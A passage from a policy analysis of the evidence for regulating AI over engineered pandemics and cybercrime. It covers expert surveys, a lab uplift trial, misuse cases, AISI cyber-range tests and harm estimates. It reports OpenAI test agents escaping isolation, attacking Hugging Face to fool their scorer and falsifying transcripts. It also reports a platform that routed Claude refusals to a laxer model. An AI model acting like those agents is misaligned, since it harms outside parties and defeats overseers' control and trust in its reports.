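Sceptics had predicted something like this laboratory result, pointing to the practical skill, materials and equipment that biology requires. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded in December 2024 that the available scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biology. The US National Academies noted in 2025 that specialised design tools can propose a biological structure, but somebody still has to make and test it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear how far the models' strong results carry over to a real attack, given the remaining practical obstacles.

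The 2025 trial supports the objection. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows a manual technique better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group lost confidence in the models, while the group without AI grew more convinced that the models would have helped. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and a beginner would struggle to notice such an error. People who used the models more did no better in cell culture than people who used them less.

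But the trial also shows that the skill barrier is lower than some people suppose. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. More than half of the novices managed it from internet sources alone. Five people with no AI completed all three central tasks in eight weeks. These were simplified exercises in an already equipped laboratory, and completing them would not have enabled any of the five to make a weapon. Still, a policy that relies on a lack of hands-on skill to stop attackers has to account for the few people who learn quickly, since an attacker could be one of them.

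The objection is also weaker for people who already have the skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. SecureBio's specialists came to a similar view after about 22 hours of conversation with GPT-5.5. They thought the model was probably of limited use to novices because it tended to withhold practical detail, but that it might still help experienced people choose a line of research and identify the difficulties. No published trial as large as Active Site's has tested trained biologists at the bench, which is a serious gap because they are the people most able to do harm.

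It's reasonable, then, to accept the sceptics' account for novices today, but to be cautious about extending it. Automated laboratories may reduce the manual work, and Hong and colleagues note that their result may not hold once developers connect models to such tools. The trial also supplied materials and equipment, so it didn't test whether AI helps people to obtain them.

### Expert estimates

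Tests and trials measure parts of the danger, and it takes judgement to get from those parts to the probability of an epidemic. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reported the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in geopolitical prediction. It asked them for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3 per cent. When the institute asked them to suppose that AI had matched the top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5 per cent. The forecasters gave similar answers. (*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a risk model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, has the annual risk from a lone attacker rising from 0.15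 to 1.0 per cent if AI greatly widens the number of people with the necessary skills.)

Most of the participants thought that AI would reach that score only after 2030, but SecureBio and the institute found that o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the danger is now five times what it would otherwise have been.

The experts' answers to another question suggest that the fivefold increase should not be treated as a measurement. The institute also asked about a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent, slightly lower than if AI merely did well on the test. Perhaps the experts took a good test score as a sign that much else had changed, including what people could do in the laboratory. If so, the 2025 trial undermines that inference, since models that beat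 virologists on the test gave novices no reliable advantage in the laboratory. The two medians come from separate questions and a small panel, so the discrepancy may be partly noise.

The experts expected the risk in the influenza scenario to fall from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent if developers kept their models closed and hardened them against misuse, and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. That would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The estimate is for both measures together, so it is not evidence that rules on developers alone would work.

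*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5 per cent if governments and companies carry on as they are, and at 12 per cent if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

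Neither number is an estimate of the risk of a pandemic. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale harm to institutions, such as the collapse of democracy. "Dangerous capabilities" covered deception, political manipulation and hacking as well as weapons, whether the harm came from misuse or accident. A separate category for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21 per cent, combined biological weapons with malicious software. A participant who expected one cyberattack costing more than $100 billion and no epidemic could have given a high figure in either category. Saeri and colleagues also say that the probabilities summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that modest changes to the definitions could have moved a risk above or below 10 per cent.

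The Forecasting Research Institute returned to the subject between May and June 2026, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Its panel gave the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity. The differences between the surveys come largely from what they asked:

| Survey | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Epidemic caused by people, over 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a test |
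| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | From dangerous AI capabilities: over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or civilisation-scale harm of another kind | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5%, or 12% with pragmatic measures |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.08% with slow AI progress, 1% with rapid progress |

Only the top row concerns disease. If its higher figure applied in each of five years, the total risk would be about 7 per cent, a third of the Delphi estimate, even though the row's threshold for deaths is ten times lower. The 2026 panel also ranked the most likely sources of a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. Cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure came first, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon came in a lower tier, with transport accidents. The ranking provides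 little evidence about which danger could kill millions, but it shows that not all experts who worry about AI are worried about a pandemic.

### Disclosed attempts

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five cases involving scientists whom the company banned. Anthropic believes that no other firm had published such evidence. The company withholds the countries, institutions and technical details, and does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

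In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project intended to give a virus more dangerous properties. The applicants presented the project as civilian research, but it was to take place at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a commercial platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude, Anthropic's model, from countries where the company offers no service. The platform's developers had designed it to use another company's more permissive model for questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and the research continued.

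A researcher in another country used Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan work on a virus that could have become better adapted to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this person from using its stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had helped mainly with clerical work and data analysis. A third customer, who reached Claude through a reseller, had the more capable Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The remaining two cases concerned toxins, which don't spread from person to person, and both projects had at least partly medical aims.

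The knowledge tests, the laboratory trial and most of the debate concern untrained outsiders who want to do harm. Anthropic's cases concern working scientists, several of them with state support and proper laboratories, so the objection that attackers would lack hands-on skill hardly applies. These scientists also needed AI less. States ran biological weapons programmes long before language models existed, and AI speeds up a scientist who can already do the work, whereas a novice would need it to provide the ability itself. The time saved could still matter to a weapons programme, but none of the trials measured it.

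Outsiders also can't check cases whose details a company withholds, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are evidence that people with access to dangerous biology want these models and will evade controls to get them, but Anthropic denies that they are evidence of an imminent threat to which Claude contributes.

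These cases also bear on how easily a determined user can switch models, which is the weakest point in the argument for regulating developers. The platform automatically redirected blocked questions to a competitor. Filters confined the researcher to weaker models, which gave less help than the best model would have. Two cases can't show which outcome is more common.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

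Companies have tightened their safeguards, although none has shown that a model can enable an attack. Anthropic says its 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly showed that those models could not give meaningful help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous research, so it gave them narrower safeguards, aimed mostly at stopping novices from getting help with known weapons. Tests of newer models no longer gave a clear answer, so Anthropic restricted a wide range of biological questions on its strongest models, especially Claude Fable 5, "out of an abundance of caution".

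In effect, the company reversed the burden of proof. It restricted little while its tests could show that a model was safe, and once they no longer could, it restricted a good deal without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. This makes sense because the company can relax safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, after losing some customers and annoying some scientists, but it can't take back help it has already given without safeguards that were needed. The laboratory evidence doesn't show that the safeguards are unnecessary, since the only large trial used models from 2025 and tested only beginners.

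Companies can't wholly avoid blocking legitimate research when they guard against misuse, because a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker may ask the same question. Anthropic admits that a filter can't tell them apart in highly technical fields, and it now thinks the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is to give them to people whose identity and institution it has checked. Safeguards also vary between companies, which matters because attackers can choose whose model to use. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 99 per cent of harmless biological questions but refused only 66 per cent of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent.

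A company's decision to add safeguards is not further evidence that the danger is real, because the company is responding to the same ambiguous tests that everyone else can read. Legislators who cite both the tests and the safeguards would be counting the same evidence twice. The safeguards do show that at least the largest companies can afford precautions, which matters when estimating what a law would cost.

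### What each grade of evidence supports

No observed harm supports the claim that AI makes an engineered pandemic more likely, because nobody has connected any of Anthropic's cases to an attack or a release.

AI models have demonstrated strong biological knowledge but only a weak ability to help with laboratory work. The best models outscore every virologist who has taken the main test, and they make beginners about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. In the laboratory, models from mid-2025 gave beginners no statistically reliable advantage. The best estimate is a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, and the data make a gain above 2.6 times unlikely for beginners using those models. No comparable result exists for trained biologists or for models from late 2026.

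The claim that AI multiplies the danger by five or more is based on modelled scenarios. It could be right even if AI helps only a little in the laboratory, since AI might also lead more people to try, or help those who are already skilled. But that part of the estimate is expert judgement, and the same experts were wrong by several years about when AI would pass the test they based their estimate on.

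AI more likely than not raises the chance of an engineered pandemic by some amount, which is all the second premise of the case requires. The size of the increase still matters to legislators. Suppose that the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is 0.3 per cent without AI, and that the chance rises in proportion to the uplift. An uplift of 1.4 times then adds about 120 expected deaths a year, and an uplift of five times adds about 1,200. Deadlier epidemics would raise both figures. A cheap duty to test models could be worth having at the lower figure, but a rule that delayed medical research for months would need a figure closer to the higher one, or a reason to give rare disasters extra weight. The most useful new evidence would be a second laboratory trial with current models, enough participants to detect a doubling, and a group of trained biologists as well as beginners.

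## The case from observed cyber harms

The argument for regulating AI because of cyberattacks resembles the one about pandemics, but it needs one premise fewer. Its supporters don't have to defend acting before the first attack, because attacks happen every day. The four premises are:

1. Cybercrime already does great harm, and investigators can count much of it.
2. AI adds to that harm.
3. Existing law and markets do not prevent enough of it.
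4. Rules on AI developers would reduce it at a bearable cost.

The evidence for the first premise is far better than the evidence that an engineered pandemic could kill millions. But cybercrime was already expensive before capable language models existed, so large losses alone are not a reason to regulate AI. Most of the dispute is about the second and fourth premises.

### What cybercrime costs

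Estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Some of the highest come from security companies, which gain publicity from large numbers. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) compares 27 estimates and produces its own of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion of this, mostly to fraud. Business losses and repairs account for another $200 billion, and the remaining $100 billion is spent on defence. The total leaves out stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations and harm to national security, which nobody can measure well.

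The business figure starts from a British government survey. In one year, 43 per cent of businesses had a breach or attack, 16 per cent of those suffered a bad outcome, and the worst incident cost each of them £8,260 on average. That averages about $726 across all businesses surveyed. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied this by 3 to allow for other incidents in the same year, by 1.4 million for the number of British businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. They got roughly $175 billion, which they round up. They admit that the factor of three is a guess, and scaling to the world economy assumes that losses rise in proportion to national income.

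The figure for individuals may be too low. It comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who had lost an average of $49 each to six kinds of online crime. To estimate losses from all kinds, the researchers needed the share of crime that the six cover, which they give as 30 per cent for 2019 and 14 per cent for 2024. They used the older value to get $200 billion. The newer one, which reflects the growth of investment and cryptocurrency fraud, would give more than $400 billion. The total stays within their range either way.

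Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the global estimate. Most people who complain to the FBI live in the United States, which has about a quarter of the world economy. A former head of the FBI's complaint centre estimated that only 10 to 12 per cent of American victims came forward. The FBI also counts mainly the money criminals took, and leaves out most spending on repairs and defence. Multiplying $16.6 billion by 3.8 for the rest of the world and by ten for unreported crime gives about $630 billion. That is close to the survey-based estimate, but the tenfold correction is probably too large, since people who lose a lot have more reason to complain. If victims reported nine in ten crimes, the same calculation would give only $70 billion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats the FBI's figure as a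 lower bound.

The FBI counted $20.9 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, up 26 per cent from the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud made up 85 per cent of the total. The policy debate, however, is mostly about models that break into computers, and a rule that stopped such break-ins would not prevent most of these losses. It would prevent some fraud indirectly, because fraudsters often use personal data that hackers have stolen.

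### AI's share of the losses

In its report for 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about 4 per cent of all reported losses. The complaints involved scams that used cloned voices, fake profiles, forged documents and bogus videos.

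The 4 per cent does not measure uplift. Victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message, so the FBI will have missed some cases. But a scammer who used a cloned voice might have taken the same money with an ordinary phone call.

Cybercrime totals don't show how much AI has contributed either. If AI increased cybercrime by 20 per cent, it would add about $100 billion a year to the cost, a level at which some AI companies say they would need stronger precautions. But Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to reveal such an increase directly, so AI's share of this observed harm is still an estimate. Evidence for the second premise has to come from tests of what models can do and from individual attacks.

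### What the models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and none completed the attack. In April 2026, according to AISI, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. AISI has since built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, of a fictional research company's network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in.

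| Model | 32-step attack | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Never completed | – |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 attempts | – |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 3 of 10 attempts | – |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Nearly all steps on average | Never completed |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (autumn 2026) | – | Every completed run |

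The later Mythos result comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the GPT-5.6 Sol result from The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. AISI also tracks the length of the longest hacking tasks that models complete four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert would take. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Both models did so well on the longest tasks, of up to 12 hours, that the test can barely measure their ability.

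*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that a model solved Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test that took five months to design and build, the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models did original security research during the test, something AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations.

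AISI lists many reasons for caution, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human team was defending the network. The simulated network was small, had none of the cloud services that most organisations use, and lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the setup also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

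Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found similar limits. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Together, the tests suggest a real danger to organisations with ordinary or weak defences, but they establish much less about the best-defended ones. They also don't measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker, since AISI tested the models working alone.

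Mythos alarmed governments because it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay by Jiwon Lim for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In testing, it developed a working attack in 72.4 per cent of its attempts, and it identified thousands of serious flaws.

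### Old crimes at higher speed

Lim mainly argues that such feats are weak evidence of what criminals do. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89 per cent more attacks by AI-using groups in 2025 than in 2024, but most of those attacks relied on familiar methods. AI has made deceptive emails more convincing, sped up research on targets, and reduced the labour an attack requires. Lim therefore advises policymakers to strengthen ordinary defences, such as identity checks and quick patching, rather than plan around autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure.

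CrowdStrike's figure deserves even more caution than Lim gives it. If attackers adopt AI at the same rate as everyone else, the number of attacks by AI users will rise even if total attacks stay the same.

However, the essay mostly fails as an objection to the case from observed harms. A criminal who does the same thing twice as fast can rob more people, and Lukosiute and colleagues note that efficiency alone could produce the 20 per cent increase. Lim's argument is a stronger objection to forecasts of a single huge attack, and it is also a reason to spend on ordinary defence whatever happens to AI developers.

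The essay also predates attackers' use of ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to probe networks for weaknesses. Its creator published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI warned in November that attackers had used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and other targets. In South Korea, they stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

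The thefts linked to ARTEX are real, but early reports overstate some of the harm. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that one campaign gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the number refers to attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November, but nobody knows how many belonged to criminals, so the scale of the attacks is unknown.

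CrowdStrike thinks moderately skilled groups benefit most from these tools, because they can spot a model's mistakes. Lim describes a single operator who breached nine Mexican government agencies with help from Claude and ChatGPT but still directed every stage. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reached a similar view, but called for tests against active defenders. The newer evidence suggests that the gains are spreading to less skilled attackers, which would increase both the number of attempts and their success.

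James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, considers the alarm about Mythos overstated. He attributes some of it to a publicity campaign meant to win favourable regulation, but the FBI and AISI, which have no model to sell, have also issued warnings. He argues that Russia, China and other leading powers have had similar abilities for years and already break into most of what they want, so a cheaper tool adds little. His point about states is persuasive, although outsiders can't check what intelligence agencies are able to do. Lewis himself expects a surge in cybercrime, because people who lacked the resources to attack will now be able to. He denies only that the surge would threaten human existence, a claim that is not part of the case from observed harms.

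### Three incidents and the question of cause

Three widely reported incidents of 2026 involved AI in quite different ways.

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, took place in July while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated with a colleague from another research group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had received tasks that, by mistake, were impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

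The investigation has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and found small falsifications by the agents in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they assessed. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing. These limits do not cast doubt on the cause, since the attack would not have happened without the agents. But the attack was not misuse, so it does not add to the count of AI-aided crimes.

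In October, researchers who had used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, reported two critical flaws, and its maintainers issued emergency fixes. By 26 October attackers had broken only into a researcher's decoy servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). AI probably led to the discovery, but the measurable harm by then was mostly disruption, as organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites for fear of attacks. Without the audit, criminals might have found the flaws first.

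Later the same month, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a theft that the FBI blamed on North Korea. The hackers hijacked an AI tool during the theft. The security executive Ori Segal pointed out in The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI.

The Binance theft shows how much estimates of AI-related losses depend on the definition. The stolen sum is seven times all the AI-related losses the FBI recorded in 2025. Counting every crime in which AI played a part could therefore produce a sevenfold rise from this theft alone, while counting only losses that criminals could not have caused without their own AI model might add nothing. The narrower count is the relevant one for rules on misuse, because safeguards on the models attackers use would have made no difference to an attack through the victim's own tool.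 A rule about how companies secure the AI tools they install might have helped, but it would apply to exchanges and banks as well as AI developers.

### What law and markets leave undone

Hacking and fraud are already crimes almost everywhere, so the gap is mostly in enforcement. Most victims never report the crime, and many culprits live in countries that will not extradite them. Lim expects AI to make investigation harder, because analysts identify criminal groups partly by their writing and programming habits, which disappear when AI produces the text and code. Lewis concludes that governments should disrupt criminal networks and punish hostile states, as he thinks they should have done for the past decade. If governments can improve enforcement, rules on AI developers are partly a substitute for doing so.

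Markets work better against cybercrime than against pandemics. Companies spend around $200 billion a year on cybersecurity products and services, largely because they suffer the losses themselves. They have less reason to protect other people, such as bank customers whose stolen data criminals later use for fraud. AI developers bear almost none of the cost of cybercrime. Bankruptcy would limit their liability less than in a pandemic, since a large developer could pay for the damage from most single attacks. But thousands of victims, each with a modest loss, would have to prove what a model contributed to that loss.

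Developers' voluntary policies on cyber risk vary. When Anterola and colleagues compared them in July 2026, OpenAI's threshold for extra precautions depended on what a model can do, Google DeepMind's depended on how much harm the model might add, and Anthropic had dropped its cyber category. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. Anthropic was cautious enough to hold Mythos back even without a written threshold, but outsiders had no stated rule by which to judge that decision.

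Laws written for catastrophes do not cover all of this harm. California's billion-dollar threshold applies to a single incident, while most of the cost of cybercrime comes from many small ones. Even WannaCry, the malicious program that spread worldwide in 2017, cost at most about $10 billion, roughly a fiftieth of the estimated yearly cost of cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues think the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI could cover the accumulated harm, because it calls for developers to assess whether they are enabling large-scale attacks and does not clearly limit this to single events.

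### How much time rules on models would buy

The fourth premise faces the same objection as its counterpart in the pandemic case, that attackers will switch to unregulated models, and here there is direct evidence that many do. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly connected it to Chinese models, above all a cheap DeepSeek family that showed no visible safeguards when users described their work as security testing. The safeguards on American models may have pushed some of these attackers towards weaker models, but they didn't stop the attacks.

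Rules on the best closed models can still delay attackers' access to the newest abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated network attacks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has few of them. AISI also warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon a downloadable model will match Mythos. Price is no obstacle to switching to downloadable models, since a long run at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far.

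A delay of a few months is more useful here than it sounds, because software makers can use it immediately to find and repair flaws. But the benefit depends on whether everyone else installs the repairs. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, and his advice to take unsupported old systems offline implies that many still run them. A four-month head start does little for a hospital that takes a year to replace its software. A delay also does little to prevent fraud, which doesn't require a software flaw.

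The problem of attackers switching to other models does not apply to the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was one it used only for internal research, and the attack happened during the sort of testing a pre-release rule would require. A duty to test models before release would not have prevented the attack, but a duty to contain them securely during testing might have. Attackers could not evade that duty by downloading another model.

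### Whether limits on models disarm defenders

The security specialist Joshua Saxe wrote *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* in response to the US government's brief ban on Mythos. He argues that restricting the best models helps attackers. In his experience, attackers could already enter most networks when they chose to, so finding more software flaws helps them little. If a shortage of flaws had been holding them back, he reasons, AI would have caused a visible surge in breaches, and he sees none. Defenders, by contrast, have always been short of labour, and AI agents could search for flaws, repair them and check systems in numbers that no company could hire. Saxe wants as many defenders as possible to have the models, including students, volunteers and large companies. He says people raised the same fears about encryption in the 1990s and about earlier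 security testing tools, and that openness was the right choice each time.

The PHP audits fit Saxe's account, since friendly researchers found the flaws first. The absence of a flood of breaches is weaker evidence. Saxe wrote before the ARTEX attacks, and if a 20 per cent rise in losses can't be detected in the available statistics, a moderate increase would not look like a flood. For the same reason, no one can show that the increase has happened.

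His argument also applies only to rules that limit access. When a developer has to test a model, report an incident or contain its own experiments, defenders lose only the time by which the release is delayed, if any. Limits on access can also favour defenders, as Anthropic's did when it offered Mythos to companies repairing their software. Saxe would reply that a vetted list favours large firms and misses the volunteers and academics he wants included, which is a real drawback of such schemes. Older models may partly make up for this exclusion. AISI had several models examine one of its own systems, and all of them found problems worth fixing.

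A reader asked Saxe whether the case for openness also holds for social engineering, which means tricking people instead of machines. It looks weaker there, because audits can't stop victims from believing a familiar voice. Banks and phone companies can use AI to detect scams, but the volunteers Saxe wants to equip would mostly look for software flaws, while fraud accounts for most of the losses the FBI counts.

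Saxe says he would support locking down a model if the evidence justified it, but he doesn't specify what evidence. Panjabi proposes agreeing on warning signs in advance for biology, and that approach would suit this dispute well. Yearly losses are too uncertain to serve as a warning sign. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest narrower ones, such as how much AI-written code turns up in malicious software and how often criminals discuss adopting AI tools. Investigators could also record whether an AI agent took part in each breach they examine and whether the attacker could have succeeded without it.

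## How the two cases differ

Researchers have estimated that AI might add about $100 billion a year in harm through epidemics and $68 billion through cybercrime. These averages are too close to help much in ranking the two dangers, so a comparison has to look at how each kind of harm happens and what people can learn beforehand.

### Two estimates of the yearly harm

Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI made the biological estimate in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. It covers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are caused by one person or a group of up to five. He began with the number of people able to do the laboratory work, subtracted those whom practical obstacles or the police would stop, and multiplied the rest by the fraction who would try in any year. He put that fraction at 0.3 per million for biologists with laboratory PhDs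 and 0.03 per million for other science graduates. He also assumed that one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people on average. The result was a yearly chance of 0.15 per cent and about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

He then supposed that a trial showed future AI enabling an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to do the laboratory work, and that judges appointed by US security officials rated the attack plans it helped to write as satisfactory. On these assumptions, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and twice as many people without biology PhDs try because their odds are better. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, to 1.0 per cent. It rises less than the number of capable people because trained biologists account for most of the original risk, and AI only doubles the share of them who could succeed.

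Expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year, with a 90 per cent range from 1,200 to 305,000. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at $100 billion, using the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's figure of $8.75 million a life. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed his analysis and gave somewhat lower figures. They estimated that the yearly chance rises from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Because they worked from his analysis, their rough agreement supports it less than separate estimates would.

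The $100 billion may also be too low on Righetti's own assumptions. One per cent of 2.5 million is 25,000 deaths a year, well above 14,000. The published total seems to be the median of 100,000 simulated runs, which gives little weight to the few runs with enormous death tolls. Expected harm usually means the average, which would put the extra damage nearer $200 billion.

To make the cyber estimate, Anterola and colleagues divided the figure of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimated how many more attempts there would be, and how many more would succeed, if anyone could buy access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The estimated added harm came to $67.9 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of it from mass-market crime, such as deceptive emails and off-the-shelf malicious software.

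That total excludes AI's help to defenders, which the researchers expect to be greatest against mass-market crime. The total would fall to $55.5 billion if defenders prevented a quarter of the added harm from such crime, and to $30.7 billion if they prevented three-quarters.

| | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| AI ability assumed | Teaching laboratory work to a degree that no published trial has shown | That of Mythos Preview, with public access |
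| Added harm a year | 12,000 deaths, or about $100 billion | $67.9 billion, or $30.7 billion with strong AI defences |
| Range | 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year in total | Roughly $14 billion to $136 billion, if it scales with the uncertainty about all cybercrime |
| How the harm arrives | About one epidemic a century | Many losses every day |

The cyber figure is about $186 million a day. The biological figure is an average over many years without an epidemic and a rare year in which one kills 2.5 million people, a loss of about $22 trillion at $8.75 million per life. Even at the higher rate, there is more than a one in three chance that a century would pass without such an epidemic. The dollar totals also hide the fact that the cyber losses are mostly money that victims lose and defenders spend, while the epidemic losses are mostly deaths. Someone who thinks a life is worth more than $8.75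 million will rank the epidemic first, whatever the probabilities.

Both estimates rest on assumptions. Righetti acknowledges that the share of people who would attempt an attack is a matter of judgement. Anterola and colleagues adjusted their ten kinds of attack until the baseline harm added up to $500 billion, so the large share from mass-market crime is a modelling choice, not a finding. They also held the harm from each successful attack constant, so their estimate excludes the possibility that AI makes single attacks much more harmful. Righetti's average, by contrast, depends heavily on the largest disasters. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the average death toll fell from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million.

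Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biology and concluded that nobody could yet set a threshold for it. In cybercrime, analysts have data on the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage from a success, and can correct a wrong estimate. Nobody has observed any of the three for a sophisticated biological attack. The researchers also found no biological test that covers a whole attack, leaves room for models to improve and has been checked by outsiders. For cyber, they could propose a simple trigger based on whether a model ever completes AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

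The two groups' different decisions about publishing a biological number make sense given their aims. Righetti wanted to help governments and companies judge whether a test result should worry them, which a rough figure with a very wide range can do. Anterola and colleagues wanted a trigger that auditors could apply to every company, and any company would contest a trigger based on guesses that nobody can check.

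### What ten quiet years can show

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that cyber risk "obviously is here now", while future models might prove very good at things related to biological threats (Milken Institute, *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, transcript, May 2026).

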